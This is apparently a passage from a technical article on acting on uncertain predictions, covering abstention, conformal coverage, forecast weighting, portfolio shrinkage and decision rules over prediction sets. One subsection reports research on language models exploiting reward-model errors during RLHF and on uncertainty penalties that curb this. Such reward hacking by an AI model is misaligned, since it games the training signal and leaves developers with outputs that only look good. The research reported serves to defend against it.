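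The neural network withheld predictions for many of the sickest patients. With the 20% threshold, about 21% of the patients without a prediction died, compared with 6% of the others. A hospital may want exactly these patients sent to a doctor. But the network on its own would flag only 17% of all patients who died, so the benefit depends heavily on what the doctor does.

These intervals describe uncertainty about a patient's risk of death, not about whether the patient will die. If a patient whose interval is 8% to 12% dies, the death does not show that the interval was wrong. The rule can also waste a doctor's time. If the hospital chose a threshold of 20% because treatment and no treatment are equally good at that risk, either action has almost the same expected loss for a patient whose risk is between 19% and 21%. A review helps such a patient only if the doctor has information that the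 model lacks.

### Withholding the widest intervals

Rubi and Katz tested the common rule of withholding the widest intervals against a network called SelPI, which learns to make predictions and to abstain at the same time. For each case, the network outputs a lower end L, an upper end U and a number v between 0 and 1. The point forecast is

ŷ = v · U + (1 − v) · L,

so it always lies inside the interval.

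Two additional outputs, called gates, score each case from 0 to 1. The interval gate is trained on a loss that combines the width of intervals that contain the outcome with a penalty for too little coverage among accepted cases. It therefore tends to give low scores to cases whose intervals are likely to miss the outcome. The value gate is trained on the squared error of the point forecast. The user accepts a prediction only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

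If each gate accepts 85% of cases, at least 70% must pass both, and exactly 70% do when the gates never reject the same case. A further penalty in training applies when the joint acceptance rate falls below the minimum implied by the two targets. An extra set of outputs is trained on all cases so that the network also learns from those the gates reject.

Rubi and Katz used 95% intervals on 18 tabular datasets, each with 308 to about 582,000 cases. They first measured how well different scores identified two kinds of failure, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure is scored as riskier than a randomly chosen other case. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows medians across the datasets. A large point error here means an above-median error in a case where the interval contained the outcome.

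| Score | Misses | Large point errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Interval gate | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Value gate | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among five models' forecasts | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Interval width was the best predictor of large point errors, better than the gate trained to predict them. This follows partly from the design. When the forecast and the outcome both lie inside an interval, the error cannot exceed the interval's width, so a large error in that case requires a wide interval.

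Width predicted misses worse than chance, with a score of 0.38, because wide intervals missed less often than narrow ones. If every interval had its stated coverage, width would contain no information about misses and would score 0.5. The lower score suggests that the widths varied more than the actual uncertainty did. Suppose the peaks on days A and B had the same standard deviation of 0.365 m. The narrow interval would miss 10% of peaks and the wide one only about 0.02%, so a user who withheld the prediction with the wider interval would discard the one less likely to miss.

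The researchers then compared the gates with the width rule on the same trained network, so the two methods differed only in which cases they accepted. When about 70% of cases were accepted, the median miss rate was 5.4% with the gates and 11.3% with the width rule. The intervals accepted by the gates were typically 9% wider, but they had a better interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, on all 18 datasets. Coverage on a dataset of diamond prices was 97% with the gates and 89% with the width rule. The gap was smaller on power-plant data, where coverage was 94% with the gates and 92% with the width rule.

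This comparison probably favors the gates, because they influenced the network's training. Training did less to improve the intervals for cases that the gates would reject, and the width rule then chose among those intervals. A user would more likely compare SelPI with an ordinary interval model combined with a width rule. Rubi and Katz report this comparison for point errors, using a version of SelPI with one gate. At 70% acceptance, the one-gate version had lower error on 14 of the 18 datasets, but the median improvement was only about 4%. On data from a ship's gas turbine, its error was more than twice as large.

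SelPI was also weak on other tasks with little noise, such as predicting the position of a robot arm, where SelectiveNet, an earlier method that gives no intervals, had smaller errors. In estimating age from the photographs of faces, SelectiveNet had an average error of 6.3 years at 70% to 80% acceptance, compared with 7.6 years for the best two-gate version of SelPI. SelPI is also trained separately for each acceptance rate, so changing the referral budget means retraining it.

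All the intervals came from one family of networks, trained to produce narrow intervals while keeping average coverage near a target. Such networks can meet the target by making some intervals too narrow and others too wide, which would make width a poor guide to which intervals miss the true value. Conformalized quantile regression, which starts from separate estimates of the two ends, might give a different result. Someone who already has a model of this kind could measure the miss rate among its narrowest and widest intervals before deciding whether to replace the width rule.

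### Coverage among accepted cases

Prediction intervals with the right coverage on average can still have too little coverage among the predictions a user keeps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intervals miss the true value, so coverage is 90%, and the user keeps only the 500 narrowest. If 80 of the misses are among those 500, their coverage is 420/500, or 84%. The withheld intervals have 96% coverage, but this doesn't make up for the shortfall because the user doesn't rely on them.

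The conformal guarantee may not hold for the cases a user chooses to accept. It assumes that a new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors, which is true of a case drawn from all cases but not necessarily of an accepted one.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows the same problem in classification with two classes. When a conformal method is uncertain, it can list both classes, which is always correct. If a method with 90% coverage lists both classes in 600 of 1,000 cases, all 100 misses are among the other 400. A user who accepts only single-class lists therefore gets 75% coverage. The paper also forecasts electricity prices and selects the times when the previous price was below a limit. An ordinary online method missed too often at those times, while a version designed for selection came close to its target.

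Calibrating only on accepted cases solves this problem. The user first settles the acceptance rule, then discards the calibration cases that fail it and uses the remaining errors to set the size of the intervals. In the example with 500 accepted cases, the new threshold is the 451st smallest error, so at most 49 outcomes lie outside their intervals instead of 80. Accepted cases are a group that the user defined in advance, like storm days, so the usual guarantee applies within the group if the accepted calibration cases and the accepted new cases are exchangeable.

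The user must choose the acceptance rule without looking at the errors in the calibration set. If the rule depends on interval width, it must use the width before correction, because widening the intervals would otherwise change which cases pass. Calibration may also push the upper end of an accepted interval above the levee. If the crew then withholds that forecast too, it makes a second selection that the calibration did not account for. A low acceptance rate can leave too few calibration cases to produce a finite interval.

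SelPI has no such correction and no coverage guarantee. Its accepted intervals had a median coverage of 94.6%, close to the 95% target, but coverage was only 85% on concrete strength data and 81% on wine quality data.

A user can also measure the intervals' coverage without adjusting them. Feng and colleagues estimate coverage as the fraction of accepted cases whose interval contains the outcome. If 420 of 500 accepted cases meet this condition, the estimate is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 87%. The calculation needs a reasonably large sample of independent cases from the population in which the model will be used.

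### When stricter thresholds do not reduce the error

Withholding the least certain predictions should make the rest more accurate, but this depends on what the confidence score measures. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied systems that rank options, such as film recommenders and systems that sort patients. The paper proves that raising the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction never lowers accuracy if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Accuracy is a weighted average across the accepted bands, so removing a band lowers it exactly when that band was more accurate than the rest.

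Doku tested this on 100,000 film ratings. One test predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and its confidence score was the number of earlier ratings for the viewer or the film, whichever was smaller. Another test predicted ratings by new viewers and used only the film's count. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error), in rating points, for the predictions that were not withheld. Its last column uses disagreement among five models instead of the count.

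| Share withheld | New viewers, count | Later ratings, count | Later ratings, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new viewers, the main problem was a lack of data, and the count measured it well. For later ratings, the error fell as the system withheld up to 10% of predictions, then rose above its starting point as it withheld more. A viewer with hundreds of old ratings looks predictable, but their tastes may have changed. Resetting the threshold on recent data did not help, because it left the order of the cases unchanged. Ensemble disagreement worked much better, although Rubi and Katz found it a poor way to select intervals. The differences are small, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from this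 one dataset.

In a medical test, Doku's system assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. Accuracy rose with the confidence score, as intended, from 35% for all stays to 86% for the most certain 8% and 93% for the most certain 3%. But a hospital that required 93% accuracy would still have to assign the other 97% of stays itself.

Users can easily check whether a confidence score ranks cases correctly by dividing held-out cases into confidence bands and comparing the accuracy of each band. In one advertising dataset, sessions that a hand-made score rated low-confidence had a higher purchase rate (9.3%) than those it rated medium-confidence (6.9%). A score trained on the same inputs put the bands in the right order.

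### Unequal abstention between groups

With a single threshold, a hospital may withhold a much larger share of predictions for one group than for another. Suppose it has 900 adult patients and 100 children, and can refer 100 of them to a specialist. If the model was trained on data from few children, 60 of the referrals might be children, so the hospital would withhold 60% of the predictions for children and about 4% of those for adults. This may benefit the children if a specialist sees them promptly, but it harms them if referral means a long wait. Separate referral limits for adults and children would even out the rates, but the hospital would then have to use some of the less certain predictions for children.

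Some methods are designed to create this difference. Feng and colleagues note that their penalty encourages abstention for minority populations with few observations. This is a reasonable precaution, since the model was trained on little data from such patients, but it means that the benefits of a fast prediction go mostly to groups that are well represented in the data.

These studies give little direct evidence on how much abstention differs between demographic groups. Li and Engelhard found large differences between patients who died and those who survived, but that comparison is by outcome, not by age, sex or ethnicity. Rubi and Katz warn that their two image datasets are demographically unbalanced and that SelPI may abstain more often for some groups, but they did not check whether it does. A hospital can check by comparing acceptance rates, errors and coverage across groups. It should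 also compare accuracy across confidence bands within each group, because a confidence score that correctly ranks predictions for adults may misrank those for children.

Unequal abstention can also be deliberate. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people a service while the model's accuracy stays high.

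## Giving an uncertain prediction less weight without discarding it

With abstention, a user either relies on a prediction fully or ignores it, even though a prediction with a wide interval usually still contains some information. A user who has other predictions of the same quantity can give the uncertain one less weight in an average. If the prediction determines the size of an action, such as an investment, the user can make the action smaller. If the user ranks options by their predictions, they can subtract a penalty from the uncertain predictions.

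### Averaging forecasts by their variance

In the invented river example, suppose one model forecasts a peak of 4.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and another forecasts 5.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.9 m. Let w be the weight of the first forecast and 1 − w that of the second. If both models are right on average and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

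The variance is lowest where its derivative, 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂², equals zero. This gives

w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Each forecast's weight is therefore proportional to 1 divided by its variance, and this holds for any number of forecasts. Here w is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9, so the combined forecast is 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 5.2 = 4.3 m. Its standard deviation is √0.081 = 0.28 m, slightly smaller than the first model's 0.3 m.

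For normal errors, σ is the width of the 90% interval divided by 2 × 1.645 = 3.29. If all the intervals are 90% intervals, the 3.29 cancels and the weights are proportional to 1/width². A prediction whose interval is three times as wide gets a ninth of the weight. This conversion assumes that the intervals have their stated coverage and that the errors have similarly shaped distributions. The widths must also vary with the difficulty of the case, but split conformal prediction with absolute errors gives every case the same width.

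Forecast errors are often not independent. Both river models may use the same rain gauge, and a clogged gauge makes both forecasts too low. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average gains the term 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂. With ρ = 0.5, this adds 0.024, and the true standard deviation is 0.32 m instead of the computed 0.28 m. The average is then worse than the first forecast alone, and a 90% interval based on 0.28 m would contain only about 85% of peaks.

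The second forecast should get a positive weight only if ρ is below σ₁/σ₂, which is 1/3 here. At ρ = 0.5, its best weight is −0.07, but the standard deviation with that weight is still 0.29 m, so dropping the second forecast makes almost no difference.

Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, simulated four estimators of the effort software tasks require: an expert, a comparison with similar tasks, a formula and an AI system. They set each estimator's weight from its mean squared error on 2,500 calibration tasks, tested the weights on 10,000 other tasks, and repeated this 30 times. The table shows how much each way of averaging the estimates reduced the typical error compared with the best single estimator.

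| Correlation between errors | Inverse-variance weights | Weights fitted by regression | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.8 | −5% | 2% | −8% |

When errors were independent, equal weights did nearly as well as inverse-variance weights, so most of the gain came from averaging itself. The regression weights minimized the combined forecast's squared error on the calibration tasks, so they accounted for correlation and shifted toward the best estimators as correlation rose. The simulation gave each estimator one fixed weight, so it doesn't show how well weights based on the width of each interval would work. The data are synthetic, and Ihsine and Ihsine work for a company that sells related software.

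Inverse-variance weights can also bias an average over different cases. Suppose half of all days are calm, with peaks around 3 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and half are stormy, with peaks around 5 m and a standard deviation of 0.9 m. The average peak is 4 m, but weighting the days by inverse variance gives 3.2 m, because each calm day gets nine times the weight of a stormy one. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, study this problem in estimating a robot's average performance from a few expensive tests. They prove that unequal weights give a more accurate average than equal ones if and only if they reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce.

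### Shrinking an action toward zero

Mahboob and colleagues base their weights on the Kelly rule, which sets the fraction b of wealth a gambler should stake on a favorable bet. If the bet gains Y per unit staked, it multiplies wealth by 1 + bY. For small stakes, the logarithm of this factor is approximately bY − ½b²Y². The average of this approximation is highest at b = E[Y]/E[Y²], which is close to the expected gain divided by the variance if the expected gain is small compared with the spread.

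The standard formula for an investor who dislikes risk is similar. Let μ̂ be the predicted return of a stock above that of a safe asset, σ the standard deviation of the return, and γ the investor's aversion to risk. The investor chooses the share of wealth ω that maximizes

ωμ̂ − ½γω²σ²,

which is ω = μ̂/(γσ²). With an invented predicted return of 4%, a standard deviation of 20% and γ = 5, the investor puts 20% of their wealth into the stock.

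The formula accounts for noise in the return but treats the predicted 4% as certain. In *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025) instead let the expected return lie anywhere between μ̂ − q and μ̂ + q. The margin q is the standard error of the prediction multiplied by a factor that depends on the confidence level, such as 0.67 for a 50% interval. The investor then prepares for the least favorable value in this range. For someone who buys the stock, that value is μ̂ − q, so the best investment is

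ω = (μ̂ − q)/(γσ²) if μ̂ > q.

If μ̂ lies between −q and q, the expected return could be positive or negative, so neither buying the stock nor betting against it is sure to have a positive expected gain, and ω is zero. The investment falls linearly to zero as the standard error grows. In the example, it falls from 20% of wealth to 10% when q is 2%, and to zero when q reaches 4%.

The range in this rule is a confidence interval for the expected return, not a prediction interval for next month's return. A stock's monthly return varies so much that its prediction interval would almost always include zero, so an investor who used it would hardly ever buy anything.

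Correlated errors also make these standard errors hard to calculate. Thousands of stocks rise and fall together, so a month of data contains far less independent information than the number of stocks suggests. Liao and colleagues used two methods to account for this. The first uses the standard error of a simpler regression. They proved that this regression's predictions have the same limiting distribution as the neural network's. The second briefly retrains the network on artificial data, created by multiplying all the stocks' errors in a given month by the same random number. In simulations, drawing a separate number for each stock greatly understated the uncertainty.

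The researchers used US stock data from 1955 to 2021, with 123 characteristics per company. They retrained the network every year and tested the portfolios from 1983 onward, using the larger of the two standard errors. The table shows results for the largest companies with 20 years of history. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation. The second and third columns are for the 500-company portfolio.

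| Confidence level | Stocks with no position (median) | Average yearly return above safe asset | Sharpe ratio, 500 companies | Sharpe ratio, 750 companies | Sharpe ratio, 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty ignored | 0% | 30.4% | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 25% | 39% | 18.9% | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 71% | 10.7% | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| 75% | 90% | 4.7% | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

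Moderate shrinkage improved the Sharpe ratio in all three portfolios, but shrinkage at the 75% level made the ratio worse than ignoring uncertainty did. The largest fall in the value of the 500-company portfolio was 68% without shrinkage and 27% at the 50% level. Much of that difference comes from investing less, which an investor could also do by reducing every position equally. The Sharpe ratio is a better test because an equal reduction would not change it. The 500-company portfolio's improvement in this ratio is small compared with the effect of chance, which typically moves a Sharpe ratio measured over 39 years by about 0.2. However, chance affects portfolios of the same stocks in similar ways.

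Liao and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose stocks for a fund that cannot sell short. They excluded the smallest quarter of companies and compared two portfolios. The first held the 100 stocks with the highest predicted returns and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.81. The second held the 100 stocks with the highest predicted returns among those whose predicted return was significantly above zero, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.09. They caution that the characteristics they used were particularly successful during the sample period, so the differences between strategies are more informative than the returns themselves.

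Uncertainty can also shrink an investment without reducing it to zero. *Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (Herculano, 2026) estimates 1,215 coefficients from only 120 months of data, so very different investment rules fit almost equally well. The method applies a position limit to each plausible rule and averages the resulting positions. Suppose positions must stay between -1 and 1, and the best estimate is 0.8. If the plausible positions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average after applying the limit is 0.78. If the standard deviation is 2, many of them hit the limit on one side or the other, and the average falls to 0.30.

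In Herculano's tests, giving uncertain predictions less weight kept a median of 45% of the original position, close to the fraction that would have worked best in hindsight. Varying the positions over time earned about 2.1 percentage points a year before trading costs. After costs, a version designed to trade less did about as well as the best fixed allocation.

### When the strongest predictions are the most uncertain

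Shrinking uncertain predictions can weaken the ones that matter most. In *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink (2026) ranked up to 100 AI-related US stocks by expected return and trained a second model to predict how wrong each stock's rank would be. The strategy buys the top ten stocks and bets against the bottom ten. A stock ranked at the 95th percentile can turn out up to 95 percentiles lower, while one in the middle can be wrong by at most 50. Predicted errors therefore tended to be largest for the stocks the strategy traded. The median correlation between uncertainty and prediction strength was 0.62, so dividing positions by uncertainty mostly reduced those with the strongest predictions.

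Sanderink instead reduced positions by 30% for the most uncertain 15% of stocks and left the others unchanged. A separate switch stopped all trading when the model's recent rankings had been poor. The second model could not replace this switch because its uncertainty, averaged across stocks, predicted the ranking's bad days no better than chance. The switch stopped trading on 47% of days. The ranking was better than random on 80% of the remaining days, compared with 66% of all days.

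The evidence that the 30% reduction improves returns is weak. The final test covered only 14 months, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for it. In one, the reduction raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.38 to 0.93, but a continuous rule corrected for the strength of the prediction reached 0.95. In the other, the reduction raised it from 0.19 to 0.32, and the continuous rule lost money. Trading every day, without the switch or any adjustment for uncertainty, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.65 over the same months.

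Blending river forecasts with the seasonal average has the same problem. The highest forecasts probably have the widest intervals, because the records contain few similar floods.

### Subtracting a penalty from uncertain rewards

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. The language model learns to produce answers with high scores, so it tends to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be too high by about 2.5 points on average. If some scores are less certain than others, the highest score is likely to be one of the less certain ones.

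*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which one of two answers has a slightly higher estimated reward but a much less certain one. Ordinary training favors it anyway. A penalty can reverse the order:

adjusted score = estimated score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets how much the uncertainty counts.

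In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured uncertainty as the variance among five reward models' scores. Suppose the five models score one answer 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and another 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11. The second answer has the higher mean, 6.0 against 5.4, but its variance is 8 against 0.24. Subtracting λ times the variance from each mean, with λ = 0.5, gives 5.3 for the first answer and 2.0 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

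The researchers trained the small reward models on the judgments of a much larger one, which stood in for human raters. They also reversed 25% of the judgments to imitate disagreement among people. One test generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and chose the one with the highest score. With the variance penalty, the chosen answers kept improving as more candidates were added, while scoring by the plain average of the five models eventually led to worse choices. The final quality was roughly 75% higher than with a single reward model.

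In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty reduced the problem, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without the ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and at that size it noticeably reduced performance. The five reward models had the same training data and pretrained starting point, so all five could still give an answer similar scores that were too high.

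The variance penalty has an odd feature. In the example, it lowers the second answer to 2.0, although none of the five models scored it below 3. It treats a surprisingly high score as just as bad as a surprisingly low one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the mean, the variance penalty and the lowest score in the ensemble are limits or approximations of a single formula. A formula with this property is

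−(1/η) · log E[exp(−ηr)],

where r is the uncertain reward and η sets the degree of caution. It approaches the mean when η is close to zero and the lowest score when η is very large. For small η it is approximately the mean minus η/2 times the variance. With η = 1, the exact formula gives the second answer 4.2 instead of 2.0, and the first answer still wins.

Later work has tried other measures of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model that outputs a distribution for each answer, and calculates uncertainty during training by comparing that distribution with recent ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) penalizes disagreement within an ensemble and among simulated human raters, with a separate weight for each.

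Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical answers. A large reconstruction error indicates an unusual answer, for which the reward model's score is less reliable, so they used the error as a penalty on the score. They chose the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem. When they used the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates and fell to 71.5% at 512. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 was 81.1%.

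The result depended on the measure of uncertainty. Across the penalty strengths tested, a penalty based on a network trained to reproduce random features, instead of the reward model's own, reached at most 74.9% accuracy with 512 candidates, compared with 81.0% for the original method. On harder problems, the reward model's scores contained so little useful information that ignoring them worked better than subtracting a penalty from them. In one set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy with 512 candidates was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty, and 22.1% from choosing the most typical answer.

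In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduce an answer's influence on training when its conformal prediction interval is wide. Their method modifies GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their example, a concise, helpful answer scores 8 and a repetitive one scores 20, which raises the average of four answers to 9. The algorithm then discourages the helpful answer and strongly reinforces the repetitive one. If the repetitive answer had a wide interval and counted a tenth as much, the average would be 5.8, and the helpful answer would score above it.

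Pan and colleagues report that the language model exploited the reward model's errors less and gave better answers on three datasets. However, their coverage guarantee assumes that new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers. Training changes the language model, so this assumption becomes less plausible as training continues.

### Choosing between graded weights and abstention

Graded weights work well when a partial response is useful. An investor can buy half as many shares when a forecast is uncertain, and a training algorithm can learn less from a doubtful answer. Graded weights also don't require people to handle withheld cases, which would be impossible for the many answers a language model produces in training. And they avoid the sudden change at an abstention threshold, where one prediction is used and an almost identical one is withheld.

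Reduced weights are less useful to the levee crew, because a partial barrier doesn't hold back the river. Abstention is also safer when the whole model may have stopped working, because a user who reduces the weight of individual predictions still relies on the model.

Errors in the uncertainty estimates affect the graded rules differently. If both river models' standard deviations are half as large as they should be, the inverse-variance weights remain 0.9 and 0.1, but the combined interval will be too narrow. In the stock example, halving the standard error reduces q from 2% to 1%, so the investor puts 15% of their wealth into the stock instead of 10%. A penalty would also be too small, but choosing λ on held-out cases can correct for an error that affects all predictions equally.

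Errors in the reported standard deviations do more damage when they differ between predictions. Suppose the first river model's reported standard deviation is 0.3 m but the true value is 0.9 m, the same as the second model's. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a combined standard deviation of 0.81 m, while equal weights would give 0.64 m. Limiting any weight to 0.7 reduces the 0.81 m to 0.69 m. But if the reported values were correct, the limit would increase the combined standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.34 m.

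A small error in the uncertainty estimate changes a graded weight only slightly, but it can move a case across an abstention threshold. Neither method protects the user when a badly wrong prediction has a narrow interval, because the prediction passes the threshold and gets almost full weight. Before relying on graded weights, the user should compare them on held-out cases with a rule that ignores uncertainty, such as equal weights for all forecasts or the same reduction for every investment.

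## Choosing an action that is safe across the interval

A levee crew that cannot give a forecast less weight can still use the forecast's interval to choose an action. The simplest way is the max-min rule. For each action, the crew finds the worst result across all outcomes in the interval, then picks the action whose worst result is best. The rule is called max-min because it maximizes the minimum utility, where utility is a number for how good a result is, or a loss with its sign reversed.

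In the invented river example, suppose the crew can wait, put out sandbags, or evacuate people and property. Sandbags now limit flood damage instead of preventing it. The losses are in thousands of euros.

| Action | Loss without a flood | Loss with a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sandbags | 20 | 300 |
| Evacuation | 100 | 100 |

On day A, the whole interval is below the top of the levee. The worst losses are 0 for waiting, 20 for sandbags and 100 for evacuating, so the crew waits. On day B, the interval extends above the levee. The worst losses are now 1,000, 300 and 100, so the crew evacuates. The choice depends on whether the interval includes a flood, regardless of how probable that flood is. With these losses, the rule never selects sandbags, because waiting is best if the interval contains no flood and evacuating is best if it does.

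### Who should use the max-min rule

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, showed that the rule suits someone who wants a guaranteed utility with a stated probability, not the highest average utility. The guarantee is

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the utility, a(X) the action chosen for inputs X, and ν(X) the utility promised for that case. The aim is to make the promised utility as high as possible on average. On day A, waiting costs nothing with a probability of 98.6%, so the crew can promise a loss of zero at the 90% level. On day B, the chance of no flood is only 83.5%, and the best promise at that level is the 100 for evacuation.

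They proved that if the decision maker knows only the prediction intervals and their average coverage, and α is below 0.5, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than the max-min rule. They also proved that even someone who knew the full distribution of outcomes could do no better than the max-min rule applied to well-chosen sets. Such sets can be built from the best possible policy by collecting, for each case, the outcomes for which the policy's action delivers the promised utility. Each set contains the true outcome whenever the promise holds, so the sets' coverage is at least 1 − α, and the max-min rule applied to them promises at least as much utility as the policy.

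A well-chosen prediction set can differ from an ordinary interval and lead to a different action. Suppose there is a 7% chance that the river will peak above 5.0 m and flood. A central 90% interval leaves out only the highest 5% of peaks, so it includes some flood levels and the crew evacuates. The set of all peaks up to 5.0 m has 93% coverage and includes no flood levels, so the crew could wait and still have its 90% guarantee.

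### How Risk-Averse Calibration builds its sets

Risk-Averse Calibration, the method of Kiyani and colleagues, starts from a model that gives a probability for each outcome and a utility for each combination of action and outcome. It then builds the sets in three steps:

1. For a given case and a trial coverage t, find the utility that each action reaches with probability t according to the model. Pick the action with the highest such utility, and let the set contain every outcome for which that action reaches it.
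2. Choose the t that maximizes the promised utility plus β · t, where β acts as a price for coverage.
3. Use the smallest β for which the sets contain the outcome in at least a share 1 − α of the calibration cases and the new case together. Since the new outcome is unknown, repeat this for every possible value and keep the values that fall inside their own set.

As in split conformal prediction, the guarantee needs exchangeability but not an accurate model, though poor probabilities lower the utility the method can promise.

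Because of β, the method is most cautious where caution helps most. Evacuation costs 100 on either day, but it raises the probability of keeping the promise from 83.5% to 100% on day B and only from 98.6% to 100% on day A. The method would therefore evacuate on days like B first. However, if the two kinds of day are equally common, waiting on all of them avoids a flood 91% of the time. This satisfies a 90% guarantee that holds only on average, so an ideal version of the method would wait even on day B.

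Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays of patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. For a patient with COVID-19, the utilities of these actions were 0, 3, 10 and 8, in that order. For a healthy patient, they were 10, 2, 2 and 4.

Choosing the action with the highest expected utility under a calibrated model left over 60% of COVID-19 patients without any action. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. The model was a weak classifier, and a better one would have left less room for improvement. With these utilities, doing nothing has a higher expected utility than testing only if the model gives the patient at least a 54% chance of being healthy, so it must have given most of the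 COVID-19 patients at least that chance.

Another test applied the method to film recommendations. Recommending a film had a utility equal to the viewer's rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of zero. Compared with the expected-utility rule, the method with α = 0.05 made 75% fewer recommendations of films that viewers rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower.

### Outcomes outside the interval

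On day A, the max-min rule would recommend waiting even if a flood cost a billion euros, because a flood lies outside the interval. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that rare outcomes like this can dominate the expected loss. They propose scoring each action by

worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The crew picks the action with the lowest score.

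An action's score is the highest expected loss compatible with the interval's coverage. The outcome falls outside the interval with probability at most α. In the worst case, the most harmful outcome inside the interval occurs with probability 1 − α and the most harmful one outside it occurs with probability α. If no outcome outside is worse, the score is the worst loss inside the interval, as in the max-min rule. The derivation assumes that coverage holds for each kind of case, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average.

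For day A with α = 0.1, the scores are:

- waiting: 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100
- sandbags: 20 + 0.1 × 280 = 48
- evacuation: 100

The crew therefore puts out sandbags. If the same interval had 99% coverage, the scores would be 10 for waiting, 22.8 for sandbags and 100 for evacuating, and the crew would wait. On day B, the flood is inside the interval, so the scores are 1,000, 300 and 100, and the crew evacuates under both rules.

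The rule treats every miss on day A as a possible flood, although about half of the misses should be peaks below the interval. A one-sided interval that ends at 4.8 m with a miss rate of 5% would reduce the scores to 50, 34 and 100. Sandbags would still be the best choice, but by a smaller margin.

Wang and Dobriban also developed Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, which builds prediction sets for this rule. It works like Risk-Averse Calibration, but chooses actions and coverage using a weighted average of two losses. The loss an action stays within with probability t gets weight t, and the largest loss the action could cause gets weight 1 − t. They tested it on the same X-ray images, averaging results over 20 random splits. With the original utilities converted to losses, it made fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration but had a slightly higher average loss. A critical mistake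 meant doing nothing for a sick patient, which was always the worst possible action.

They then multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by 10, so the loss from doing nothing for a patient with COVID-19 was 100 instead of 10. The average loss of Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply as α increased. Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction remained stable, almost eliminated critical mistakes and nearly matched the average loss of the expected-loss rule. When they applied both decision rules to the same ordinary conformal sets, the new rule had lower losses for α of 0.05 or more.

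Much of this follows from the loss figures. When a patient's set contains only "healthy", doing nothing scores 10α under the original losses and testing scores 6, so both rules recommend doing nothing at any sensible α. Under the higher losses, doing nothing scores 100α, so testing is better once α exceeds 6%. Above that level, every patient gets treatment or tests under the new rule, so it cannot make a critical mistake.

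A driving experiment used street images and a standard object detector. The loss was 60 for a collision, 6 for stopping on a clear road, 2 for stopping on a blocked one, and 3 for turning, plus 2 if the turn was unnecessary. Suppose the prediction set leaves open whether the road ahead is blocked but rules out vehicles on either side. Under the max-min rule, the car turns, because the worst loss from turning is 5, compared with 6 from stopping. The new rule adds 60α to the loss from turning in case the set missed a vehicle, so the car stops once α exceeds 0.017. In the experiment, the new rule had lower losses than max-min on ordinary conformal sets when α was 0.03 or higher. Wang and Dobriban call this a toy experiment, and the loss values are invented.

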